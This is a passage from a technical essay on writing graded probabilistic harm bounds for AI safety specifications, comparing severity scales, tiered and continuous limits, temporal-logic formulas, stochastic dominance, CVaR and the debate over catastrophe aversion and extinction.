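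The chart also averages the levels as if they were quantities, which gives this risk an "expected severity" of 2.55. Such an average can hide the chance of a disaster. A risk certain to reach level 3 averages 3, and so does one with even chances of level 1 and level 5. The first kills at most 99 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million.

### The bands in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*

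*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* defines six harm severity levels, HSL-1 to HSL-6. Each figure in the table is the lower end of its band.

| | HSL-1 Marginal | HSL-2 Tragic | HSL-3 Severe | HSL-4 Devastating | HSL-5 Extreme | HSL-6 Globally catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
| Damage | $10 million | $200 million | $7 billion | $40 billion | $35 trillion | $400 trillion |
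| Unemployed for a year or more | 300 | 6,000 | 200,000 | 12 million | 15,000 | most people cannot earn a living |
| Geopolitics | small trade sanctions | border skirmishes | limited regional war | major powers clash in a strategic region | large-scale invasion or conventional war | nuclear war between major powers |
| Economy | temporary disruption of an industry | crisis at a major company | significant global market correction | vast reduction in world trade | collapse of global finance and trade | collapse of the world economy, or AI captures nearly all value |
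| Environment | local chemical spill | major oil spill | major industrial accident | rapid ice sheet collapse | runaway climate change | global ecosystem collapse |
| Society | large, disruptive protests | riots in several cities | widespread rioting, martial law | severe destabilisation of several states | breakdown of order in dozens of countries | collapse of civilisation |
| Comparable events | multi-car crash | plane crash | 9/11, Hurricane Katrina | Iraq War, Brexit | Second World War | a third world war |

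The death-toll thresholds were set first. They are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers, so the second band starts at about 21 deaths, the third at about 714 (21 × 34) and the fourth at about 39,270 (714 × 55). Each band is proportionally wider than the one below it, to reflect how AI harms can cascade through society. The starting point in the sequence was chosen because it gives practical cut-offs, so the bands are a convention rather than a measurement.

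The other figures convert deaths into money and jobs. In most columns, one death equals $10 million of damage, or about 300 people out of work for a year. At that rate, HSL-4 should start at $400 billion rather than the printed $40 billion, and HSL-5 at about a billion unemployed rather than 15,000, so the printed figures are probably mistakes. The MIT scale implies a much lower value per death, at $1 million in levels 3 and 4 and $100,000 in level 5, which pairs a million deaths with $100 billion.

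To score a harm pathway, assessors trace the steps from a property of the AI system, such as a capability, to its effects on people, and they can also work backwards from a harm to its causes. The final outcome determines the severity band. For the likelihood, they combine the probabilities of the steps over a stated period, such as one or five years. A simple misuse pathway has three:

**P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)**

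Suppose the capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is 1 in 100, and the chance that misuse kills 2,000 people is 1 in 500. The product is 1 in 50,000. The formula has no term for what the attackers would have done without the system, so the product counts attacks that would have happened anyway.

The framework sorts likelihoods into nine levels, LL-0 to LL-8, and all but the lowest span a factor of ten. A probability of 1 in 50,000 falls in LL-4, which runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A toll of 2,000 deaths falls in severity level HSL-3. A risk matrix converts these two levels into a risk level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. The likelihood levels leave a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so no level covers a limit of once in a billion years.

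When several pathways start from the same group of system properties, the report card shows only the highest risk level among them, so that milder pathways do not lower the score. But a hundred mutually exclusive pathways like this one would still score 3, although their combined probability is 1 in 500, which scores 5 in the matrix. Another output counts the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, so readers can see when there are many pathways.

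### Combining several kinds of harm

One accident can kill people, destroy property and put others out of work. A specification can convert all the harm into one unit, use the highest severity level that any kind of harm reaches, or set a separate bound for each kind. The next table applies the framework's bands to two invented events, treating one death as equal to $10 million or 300 lost jobs.

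| | Power grid failure | Toxic gas release |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 15 (HSL-1) | 750 (HSL-3) |
| Damage | $6 billion (HSL-2) | $50 million (HSL-1) |
| Out of work for a year | 60,000 (HSL-2) | none |
| Total in death equivalents | 15 + 600 + 200 = 815 | 750 + 5 = 755 |
| Highest level reached | HSL-2 | HSL-3 |

The grid failure is slightly worse when the harms are compared using exchange rates, but the gas release is a whole band worse when each event is rated by the highest level it reaches. Separate bounds for each type of harm do not rank the two events, because the gas release causes more deaths and the grid failure causes more damage and job losses.

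Exchange rates take every harm into account, but they allow many small losses to count as much as many deaths. At $10 million per death, taking $10 from each of 700 million people counts the same as killing 700. Beckers and colleagues discuss a related puzzle from the philosopher Norcross, who claims that most people consider one premature death worse than any number of moderate headaches. Adding up harms contradicts that view if each headache has a fixed value above zero, because enough headaches will then outweigh the death.

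MIT FutureTech told its experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should rate it by the highest level that any of those harms reaches. This rule is simple, but it ignores harms below that level. An attack that kills 50 people is at level 3 whether or not it also exposes the medical records of a million others. The rule also relies on cut-offs that treat different kinds of harm as equally severe, such as $7 billion of damage and 700 deaths.

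Setting a separate bound for each type of harm avoids those conversions. The framework's report card partly does this by also grouping results under six headings, which include public health, governance and critical infrastructure. Separate bounds allow a higher overall risk, since ten limits of one in a million each can add up to one in 100,000. They are still safer where people disagree about how to weigh one harm against another, because a dispute over the value of privacy then does not affect the limit on deaths.

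### Rights and human control

Loss of rights has no natural unit, so the MIT scale combines verbal descriptions with rough numbers of people. It puts "severe restrictions" on the rights of thousands at level 2 and "major" violations against thousands at level 3, so an assessor has to decide whether the harm is "severe" or "major". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix*, an Australian government table of risk consequences, has more concrete wording. For access to public services, it distinguishes between a brief inconvenience that shuts nobody out and limited, reversible problems that make access difficult for some people.

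A graded bound can use ranked levels like these, but the world model must be able to represent each one. Someone therefore has to specify which changes in a government amount to an "authoritarian takeover".

Human control over AI is even harder to grade. The severity bands in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* have no row for rights or loss of control, although its worked examples place unprecedented social control at HSL-5 and the disempowerment of humanity at HSL-6. A measure based on deaths could miss these outcomes completely. If an AI system took over the government of a country of 50 million people without killing anyone, the takeover would have a severity of zero when measured in deaths, but an authoritarian takeover is at level 4 on the MIT scale.

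A specification could instead grade loss of control by how long it lasts and whether people can reverse it. The scale would run from an hour in which operators cannot stop one system to a permanent loss of control over all major institutions. The simpler option is to add a yes-or-no limit on any irreversible loss of control to the graded bounds on deaths and damage.

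## Writing graded bounds as a formal specification

A graded bound limits the probability that the severity measure H exceeds a given level. The tiered form sets this limit at a few chosen cut-offs, and the continuous form sets it at every severity.

### The tiered form

A drafter chooses severity cut-offs s₁ < s₂ < … < sₖ and a probability limit pᵢ for each. Over the stated period, the system must satisfy

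**P(H ≥ sᵢ) ≤ pᵢ for every i from 1 to k**

Take a specification for one system over one year, with H measured in deaths:

| Cut-off | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| 1,000 deaths | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) |
| 1 million deaths | 10⁻¹⁰ (one in ten billion) |

The three events are nested, since any year with at least 1,000 deaths also has at least 10. A limit of one in a hundred on the probability of at least 1,000 deaths would have had no effect, because the limit for at least 10 deaths already caps that probability at one in a thousand. The effective limit at sᵢ is the smallest of p₁ to pᵢ, so the limits should stay level or fall as harm grows.

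A drafter might instead limit the probability of each band separately, with one in a thousand for 10 to 999 deaths, one in a million for 1,000 to 999,999 and so on. The same numbers then permit more risk, because a system can reach the limit in every band. Its chance of killing 10 or more people could be as high as p₁ + p₂ + p₃. In the example, that exceeds p₁ by only about 0.1% because the limits fall so fast, but the excess grows when many bands have similar limits. If a regulator split the middle band into ten narrower ones and gave each the same one-in-a-million limit, the permitted chance of 1,000 or more deaths would rise about tenfold. Adding a cut-off to a cumulative bound, by contrast, never permits more risk.

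The limit is constant between two cut-offs, so an accident that kills 999 people falls under the same limit as one that kills 10. This gives a developer an incentive to keep harms just below a cut-off.

Finance has a close precedent for this kind of rule. Value at Risk at the 99.5% level, which the European Union uses for insurers, is the capital a firm needs to absorb its losses in 99.5% of cases. It does not depend on how large the losses are in the other 0.5%, so it works like a binary harm predicate. Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018) replace the single level in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions* with a function that gives a maximum acceptable probability for each size of loss. A constant function gives Value at Risk, and one that falls in steps gives the tiered form. They credit the underlying principle to earlier work by Frittelli and others. Frittelli, Maggis and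 Peri (2012) argue in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* that a prudent agent accepts greater losses only with smaller probabilities.

A firm that fails such a test can raise capital until its remaining losses fit the limits. An AI developer can't offset deaths with a reserve fund, so a developer that fails has to change the system or how people use it.

In the guaranteed-safe framework, a specification produces a single number between 0 and 1, but three cut-offs produce three probabilities. The drafter can treat them as three specifications, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow, or combine them into one. To combine them, let r be the largest of the ratios P(H ≥ sᵢ)/pᵢ. The system complies if r is at most 1. Because r can exceed 1, the specification can produce r/(1 + r) instead, which stays between 0 and 1 and is at most one half exactly when r is at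 most 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops at some point. A tiered bound can be satisfied completely, but an instruction to minimise expected harm would maintain the pressure to optimise until that harm reached zero.

### A version in temporal logic

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as one language for specifications. A PCTL formula can state that the probability of reaching a certain kind of state within a certain number of steps is at most some value. Suppose the world model advances one hour at a time and its state includes a variable called "deaths", the running total of deaths the system has caused since the start of the year. With 8,760 hours in a year, the example becomes

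**P≤10⁻³ [ F≤8760 (deaths ≥ 10) ]**
**∧ P≤10⁻⁶ [ F≤8760 (deaths ≥ 1,000) ]**
**∧ P≤10⁻¹⁰ [ F≤8760 (deaths ≥ 1,000,000) ]**

F≤8760 means "at some point within 8,760 steps", and ∧ means "and". The first line therefore limits the probability of the total reaching 10 within the year to one in a thousand.

This translation works because a running total never falls. If the total reaches 10 at any point, it is still at least 10 at the end of the year, so the formula and the inequality P(H ≥ 10) ≤ 10⁻³ are equivalent. For a variable that can fall, such as the number of people without electricity, the formula would limit its highest value during the year, not the total harm.

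The formula applies at the start of the year, when the total number of deaths is zero. Almost no system would pass if the formula had to hold in every state the system can reach, because in any state where ten people have already died, the probability of reaching ten is 1. A drafter who wants continuous protection could use a rolling limit, but that needs a different variable, such as deaths over the past 8,760 hours, and the world model then has to record when each death happened.

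If the world model does not specify how people behave, the formula must hold for any behaviour, and the worst behaviour can differ from one cut-off to the next. For example, careless users might cause most small harms, while one determined attacker might cause the largest.

*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies conjunctions of the same kind. In one example, a traveller wants a journey to take less than a certain time in at least half of cases, and less than some longer time in 95%. A single strategy has to satisfy both conditions. Likewise, an AI system that meets the limit at 10 deaths only in one operating mode, and the limit at a million only in another, complies in neither mode.

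Separate limits differ from a joint limit, which bounds the probability of satisfying every condition at once. A joint limit would be useless here because a year with fewer than 10 deaths is below all three cut-offs. Requiring the system to stay below every cut-off with some probability is therefore the same as setting one limit at 10 deaths. Nested targets like these are also computationally much easier to check, in general, than unrelated ones.

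### The continuous form

The continuous form is the general graded bound, P(H ≥ s) ≤ L(s) for every s, where L can be any curve. The tiered form is the special case in which L is a step function. The Dutch limit line is a smooth example, except that it bounds frequency rather than probability.

A temporal-logic formula cannot list infinitely many cut-offs, but a verifier can guarantee a smooth curve with only a few. At each cut-off it applies the limit that the curve sets at the next one up:

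**P(H ≥ sᵢ) ≤ L(sᵢ₊₁)**

As s increases from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, the exceedance probability cannot rise, and the curve stays at or above L(sᵢ₊₁), so the system complies at every severity in between. The check is stricter than the curve. With a slope of 2 and cut-offs at 1, 10, 100 and so on, each limit is 100 times stricter than the curve at that cut-off. If each cut-off is double the last, each limit is only four times stricter, and 33 cut-offs cover everything from one death to eight billion.

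### Why the bound is a form of stochastic dominance

The curve L can itself describe a distribution of harm. Suppose that L equals 1 at zero deaths, never rises, and equals zero above the largest possible death toll. Then one can imagine a reference system whose harm, R, has exactly these exceedance probabilities, so that P(R ≥ s) = L(s) at every whole number of deaths. Substituting this into the bound gives

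**P(H ≥ s) ≤ P(R ≥ s) for every s**

This is the definition of first-order stochastic dominance, with the real system as the better of the two. A curve that breaks one of the conditions can be corrected without changing which systems meet the bound. Values above 1 become 1, the curve is held at its lowest value so far wherever it would rise, and it drops to zero above the maximum harm. If harm varies continuously, the reference distribution also needs a technical adjustment where the curve jumps, but death counts don't need this because they are discrete.

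In the three-tier example, the reference system is the worst one that the tiers allow:

| Deaths in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 9 | 99.9% |
| 999 | just under one in a thousand |
| 999,999 | just under one in a million |
| 8 billion | one in ten billion |

Comparison with a reference system gives a guarantee about expected disutility. A disutility function u assigns a number to each death toll for how bad it is. Assume only that u never falls as the toll rises. The disutility of H deaths is then u(0) plus all the increases on the way up, from 0 deaths to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on until H. The increase from n − 1 to n counts only if at least n people die, which has probability P(H ≥ n). The expected disutility is therefore

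**E[u(H)] = u(0) + Σ [u(n) − u(n − 1)] × P(H ≥ n)**

where n runs from 1 to the maximum. The formula for the reference system is the same, with L(n) in place of P(H ≥ n). No increase in u is negative, and P(H ≥ n) is never more than L(n), so every term for the real system is at most the matching term for the reference. It follows that

**E[u(H)] ≤ E[u(R)]**

For continuous harm, an integral replaces the sum. Dai, Xue and colleagues describe the same link between first-order dominance and all non-decreasing utility functions in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2023). Their variables are returns, so the better option has the higher exceedance probabilities. If harm has no maximum, the expectations may be infinite. *Optimal Loss Allocation and Reflected Free Boundaries in Systemic Risk* (2026) avoids this by considering only distributions with a finite mean and functions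 that grow at most linearly.

The result is useful because people don't have to agree on u. One person may count every death equally, another may consider a million deaths far more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths, and a third may care only whether the toll passes 100. For all three, a compliant system is at least as good as the reference. They may still disagree about whether the reference is acceptable, and few people would be happy with it, because it kills nine people in almost every year.

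The guarantee also implies the probability bound at each severity, but only if it covers every non-decreasing u. For any severity s, let u be 0 below s and 1 from s upwards. Expected disutility is then the probability of s or more deaths, so the inequality becomes P(H ≥ s) ≤ L(s).

A single disutility function isn't enough. The reference system above has about 11.8 expected deaths a year. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people, and no other harms, has only 8. It does better on expected deaths because its lack of small accidents outweighs its excess risk of extinction, but it exceeds the limit at a million deaths by a factor of ten.

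Frittelli and colleagues prove that a mixture of two acceptable distributions is itself acceptable, because a weighted average of two probabilities below a limit is also below it. So if a system complies with the bound under each of two world models, the verifier doesn't need to know how likely each model is to be right. The bound can leave two systems unranked, however, because dominance is only a partial order. If one system is more likely to kill 10 people and the other is more likely to kill 10,000, neither dominates the other, and both may pass or both may fail.

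### The largest expected harm the tiers allow

Tiers also imply a ceiling on expected harm. For any harm between zero and a maximum M, the expected harm is the area under the exceedance curve, which is the continuous version of adding up F(1), F(2) and so on for a chemical plant. Below the first cut-off nothing limits the probability except that it can't exceed 1, so this part of the area is at most s₁. Between sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ the probability is at most pᵢ, which adds at most pᵢ(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ). The total is

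**E[H] ≤ s₁ + Σ pᵢ(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ)**

where i runs from 1 to k and sₖ₊₁ is the maximum harm M. For the three-tier example, with a maximum of eight billion deaths, the parts are as follows.

| Part of the severity scale | Highest permitted probability | Width | Largest contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 990 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 999,000 | 1.00 |
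| 1 million to 8 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7,999,000,000 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | | | **12.8** |

Deaths come in whole numbers, so the largest possible harm below the first cut-off is nine deaths rather than a value just under ten. This lowers the ceiling to 11.8, the reference system's figure.

The three limits together allow fewer than three expected deaths. The remaining nine or ten come from harm too small for any tier. A drafter who concentrates on catastrophes can therefore leave most of the permitted harm unregulated. Adding a cut-off at one death, with a limit of one in a hundred, would reduce the ceiling on expected deaths from 11.8 to about 2.9.

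The ceiling also depends on the maximum harm, because in the top part of the scale the permitted probability stays at 10⁻¹⁰ however large the harm. Without a maximum, the formula gives no finite ceiling. For deaths, the maximum is the world population. For financial loss, or for a measure that counts future generations, someone has to choose one. The formula also works for any disutility u(s) that rises with harm, if u(s) replaces s throughout and the first term becomes u(s₁).

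### Limits on expected harm and on CVaR

A specification could limit an average instead of a set of probabilities. The simplest average to limit is expected harm. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall in finance, which is the average harm in the worst x% of cases, for a stated x.

Bank regulators have faced a similar choice. According to *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020), the Basel Committee decided to move from Value at Risk at the 99% level to expected shortfall at 97.5% for market risk, mainly because Value at Risk does not measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off. A graded bound would have addressed the same weakness differently.

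A graded bound already limits both averages. Any system that meets the three-tier example has at most 11.8 expected deaths a year and an average of at most about 288 deaths in its worst 1% of years. Separate limits on these averages add a constraint only if they are stricter, as in the following comparison, which caps expected deaths at 5 a year and the average in the worst 1% of years at 50.

| System | Three-tier bound | Expected deaths (limit 5) | Average in worst 1% of years (limit 50) |
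|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 9 people every year | passes | 9, fails | 9, passes |
| One-in-a-thousand chance of killing 900 | passes | 0.9, passes | 90, fails |
| One-in-ten-million chance of killing 2 million | fails | 0.2, passes | 20, passes |

Each rule rejects a system that the other two accept. The limit on expected harm rejects a system that causes steady small harms. The CVaR limit rejects one that makes full use of the space between two cut-offs. The graded bound rejects the third system, whose chance of killing a million or more people is 1,000 times the permitted level.

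The two averages give some protection against large harms. If expected harm is at most 5, the chance of s or more deaths is at most 5/s, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 5. A limit on expected harm therefore implies a limit line with a slope of one. The CVaR limit implies a similar line, 0.5/s, for harms above 50 deaths. At a million deaths, these lines permit probabilities 50,000 and 5,000 times higher than the graded bound does. At eight billion deaths, however, the CVaR line is slightly stricter than the bound's 10⁻¹⁰. Lowering the limit on either average tightens its line but doesn't make it steeper.

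Burzoni and colleagues use two normally distributed losses to show what CVaR misses. One has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the other a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their CVaR, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is about 1.33 for both, but a loss of 1.5 or more is about 40 times as likely under the second.

Their remedy is to limit the CVaR at every level, so that each worst fraction of outcomes, such as 1% or 0.1%, has its own ceiling. When the ceilings come from a reference distribution, the rule becomes second-order stochastic dominance. Expected disutility is then no higher than the reference's for anyone who is risk-averse, meaning that they consider each additional death at least as bad as the one before. This rule is weaker than a graded bound because a system can offset more frequent harm with lower severity. Suppose the reference has a one-in-a-thousand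 chance of killing 200 people. A system with a two-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 passes the CVaR test at every level but fails a graded bound based on the same reference, since 100 or more deaths are twice as likely as permitted. That stricter result is a strength only if the drafter wants to forbid such trades. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) describes another family of measures, in which the confidence level of Value at Risk or CVaR varies with the size of the loss.

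CVaR has an advantage when several systems operate together. The CVaR of their combined harm is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs, and expected harm adds up exactly, so a regulator can divide a national allowance for either one among developers. Bignozzi and colleagues show that limits on exceedance probabilities lack this property. Two systems that each kill nine people every year both pass the three-tier bound, but together they kill 18 and break the limit at 10 deaths with certainty. A regulator therefore can't split a national graded bound into equal bounds for each system, and has to model the combined harm or make each developer's limits much stricter.

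On the other hand, an average depends heavily on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. If an analyst raises the estimated chance of human extinction from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹, expected deaths rise by 7.2 and the average in the worst 1% of years rises by 720. Either increase is larger than the limit in the comparison above. Under the three-tier bound, the new estimate affects whether the bound is met at a million deaths but makes almost no difference at the other cut-offs. Bignozzi and colleagues likewise find that their measure is statistically robust in a sense that expected shortfall is not.

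They also find that benefits cannot bring a system into compliance under their measure. This matters if a drafter subtracts lives saved from lives lost. A medical AI system that saves 10,000 people in a normal year could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million and still save about 9,000 lives a year on average. It would pass any limit on expected net deaths, but the graded bound would reject it.

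### Dominance in the training of language models

Methods for training language models to be harmless have mostly limited expected harm. Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to score a response's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a comparison between the trained model's whole distribution of harm scores and that of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. In the paper's tests, this method produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and stayed competitive on helpfulness.

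The training constraint encourages dominance but does not guarantee it. It lines up the two distributions from the lowest cost to the highest, adds up the gaps where the trained model does better, and requires the total to reach a minimum. Gaps where the trained model does worse count as zero. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 10, while the trained model has a cost of 5 on 99% of responses and 100 on the rest. The total improvement is 4.95, which could satisfy the constraint even though the worst responses now have ten times the cost. To prove dominance, a verifier would have to add up the gaps where the trained model does worse and show that they total zero.

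The method also compares a model with its predecessor rather than with a regulator's limits, so a model that dominates its predecessor could still be unsafe if the predecessor was. The costs are scores that a learned model gives to text, so we can infer little about deaths or damage from a bound on them without a world model that connects the two.

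## How steep the limit should be, and what to do about extinction

A limit line C/N^α needs a value for its slope, α, as well as for C. The slope matters little for small accidents. With the same C, a slope of 2 is ten times stricter than a slope of 1 at ten deaths, and eight billion times stricter at eight billion deaths. Anyone who borrows a limit line for AI therefore has to decide whether it should extend to extinction.

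### What each slope permits

Suppose a system's F-N curve lies exactly on its limit line. The expected number of deaths a year is the sum of F(N) over every N up to the largest possible toll, M:

**C × (1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + … + 1/M^α)**

The table splits this sum into ranges of N, with M at eight billion.

| Range of N | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 2.83C | 1.54C |
| 10 to 99 | 2.35C | 0.095C |
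| 100 to 999 | 2.31C | 0.009C |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 2.30C | 0.0009C |
| 10,000 to 8 billion | 13.59C | 0.0001C |
| **Total** | **23.38C** | **1.645C** |

At a slope of 1, each tenfold range adds about 2.3C to the total, because the area under the curve C/N between any N and ten times that N is C ln 10. The total therefore has no ceiling as the largest possible toll grows. At a slope of 2, each range adds about a tenth as much as the one before, and the total stays below π²/6 times C, or about 1.65C, however large the worst accident is.

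Any slope above 1 gives a finite ceiling on expected deaths, so a regulator who wants one doesn't need a slope of 2. The ceiling is 2.6C at Farmer's slope of 1.5 and 5.6C at a slope of 1.2. Slopes of 1 and 2 also don't differ much in expected deaths, so the case for the steeper line has to rest on something else. With C at 10⁻³ a year, as in the Dutch line, a slope of 1 allows 0.023 expected deaths a year and a slope of 2 allows 0.0016.

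### The line at eight billion deaths

If the regulator extends both lines to the whole world population, again with C at 10⁻³, the limits on human extinction are:

| Slope | Highest permitted frequency | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ a year | once in 8 trillion years |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year | once in 64 billion trillion years |

The second interval is nearly five trillion times the age of the universe. Each extra 0.1 in the slope makes the limit on extinction about ten times stricter, and it would be hard to argue that 1.6 is right and 1.5 is wrong.

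Such numbers are hard to interpret. They cannot summarise a record of past events, because extinction happens at most once. They could express a degree of belief, but then they depend on how sure the analyst is of the world model. Suppose that if the model is wrong, the yearly chance of extinction is one in a million. The overall chance is then at least a millionth of the chance that the model is wrong. To meet the limit at a slope of 1, the chance that the model is wrong would have to be below about one in eight million. At a slope of 2, it would have to be below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Nobody has that much confidence in a model of human society, whether or not any test could confirm the figure.

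Probabilities this small make sense when they follow from mathematics. The chance of guessing a random 76-bit key on the first attempt is about 1.3 × 10⁻²³, which would narrowly meet the stricter limit. A developer might prove something similar about one component of an AI system, but not about the people and institutions around it.

The slope also sets priorities among harms. At a slope of 1, an extinction risk at its limit adds 0.001 expected deaths a year, the same as the risk of a single-death accident at its limit. At a slope of 2, it adds about 10⁻¹³. A regulator who rejects a system because its extinction risk is a million times over the steeper limit prevents about one expected death every eight million years. That makes sense only if deaths in huge disasters count for far more than other deaths, or if extinction is bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

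### The case for extra aversion to large accidents

The usual argument for a slope above 1 has three premises:

- A thousand deaths in one accident are worse for society than a thousand deaths in separate accidents.
- The limit on an accident should reflect how bad it is for society.
- An accident with N deaths is roughly N^α times as bad as an accident with one, for some α above 1.

If accidents of every size may contribute the same expected badness, an accident that kills N people has to be N^α times rarer than one that kills a single person, so the slope of the limit is α. At a slope of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as a million accidents that kill one person each, so each death in the large accident counts a thousand times as much as a death in a single-death accident.

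Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define the attitude behind the first premise more exactly. Someone is catastrophe averse if, of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one whose possible tolls are less spread out, and catastrophe accepting if they prefer the other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first is certain to kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the third one first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

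The first premise conflicts with the idea that every life has the same value, which implies that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one, however they happen. Standard cost-benefit analysis follows this rule, since it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum for each. A regulator who departs from the rule saves fewer lives in expectation. Suppose a regulator can remove either a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths or a 50% chance of one death, but not both. If the regulator weights each outcome by the square of its death toll, they will remove the first risk and save 0.001 expected lives instead of 0.5.

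Defenders of aversion can answer that a disaster does damage beyond the deaths. *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* models the direct, personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society. The indirect impact can grow faster than the number of deaths. For example, a town that loses a tenth of its people in a day may also lose its hospital and its main employer, but both would stay open if the same number of deaths were spread over a country and a decade.

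But the indirect impact depends on who dies as well as how many. The US President and Vice President don't travel together, because the country would suffer more from losing both at once than from losing either. Thomas Schelling gives an example in which he thinks a family should travel together. Four relatives must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die, but nobody is left to mourn the others. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. A curve based only on the number of deaths doesn't account for the difference between the leaders and the family.

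If the wider damage is the reason for a steep slope, it seems better to include that damage in the severity measure H than to steepen the slope. The scales for AI harm already count lost jobs and collapsed institutions, so a specification that uses them would count this damage twice if it also used a slope of 2 to allow for it.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject the third premise. They argue that no function of the number of deaths can represent the social impact of an accident, partly because accidents also signal trouble to come. On this view, a coach crash that kills 40 people may matter less to society than an accident that kills one person and reveals an unknown flaw in a new technology. The point applies strongly to AI, because thousands of copies of a system share any flaw that one of them has. The argument counts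 against every slope, including 1, as a model of social impact, but a limit line can still serve the more modest purpose of a rule about deaths alone.

### Whether people are in fact averse

Regulators often justify aversion to large accidents by citing public attitudes. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seem to accept many small accidents more readily than rarer, more severe ones with a smaller total impact. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, objects that agencies had built this aversion into their guidelines without evidence that lay people want it.

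The evidence gathered since then mostly points the other way. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one of these surveys, of 222 people asked about the London Underground, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300, and more than 70% chose the single-death accidents. Rheinberger's own study of road accidents estimated an exponent of 0.84, which makes an accident with 100 deaths only about 48 times as bad as an accident with one.

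Some studies, however, have found aversion to high death tolls. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent one-in-a-hundred risk for each member. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death, which rules out more than one death. A later study found the opposite, with 42 of 53 people preferring the gamble. A Japanese survey on nuclear accidents that would kill thousands and a survey of 22 senior French officials both found aversion. The nuclear result may reflect dread of one technology more than a view about death tolls in general, but people may well dread AI in the same way.

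Some of the evidence for acceptance is also weaker than the count suggests. In one study, 52 of 53 people would have given 100 islanders the same small dose of a serum rather than give 50 of them a double dose and the rest nothing. Both plans have ten expected deaths, and the equal doses produce only a slightly wider spread, with a standard deviation of 3.0 deaths rather than 2.96. The answers therefore show a strong preference for fairness but are almost no evidence about attitudes to catastrophes. Wording also has a large effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose a certain result over a gamble when the question described lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described deaths.

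Most of these questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all were hypothetical. The answers are evidence against the claim that the public wants a slope of 2 for ordinary industrial accidents, but they provide little evidence about attitudes to millions of deaths, where people may not feel the difference between two enormous numbers. Psychologists call this numbing, and it is a poor reason to care less about each death as the toll rises. A regulator who discounts the surveys because of numbing should be equally wary of treating dread as a reason to care more about each death.

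Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate this with two people and a fair coin. In the first arrangement, the coin decides whether both live or both die. In the second, it decides which of them dies. In the third, the same person dies whatever the coin shows. The expected number of deaths is one in all three. A catastrophe-averse regulator ranks the first arrangement last, although it is the only one in which the two people always share the same fate. Such a regulator also has no reason to prefer the second to the third, because exactly one person dies in both. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether people are, or should be, catastrophe averse.

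Two other reasons can still justify a slope somewhat above 1, though neither requires one as steep as 2. Such a slope puts a finite ceiling on expected deaths even if nobody knows the largest possible toll. It also leaves a margin for error in the estimates, which become less reliable as accidents become rarer.

### Whether extinction differs in kind

On a limit line, extinction is the last point on a scale of deaths, so an accident that kills 99% of humanity has almost the same limit as extinction, only 1% looser at a slope of 1 and 2% looser at a slope of 2. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end human history.

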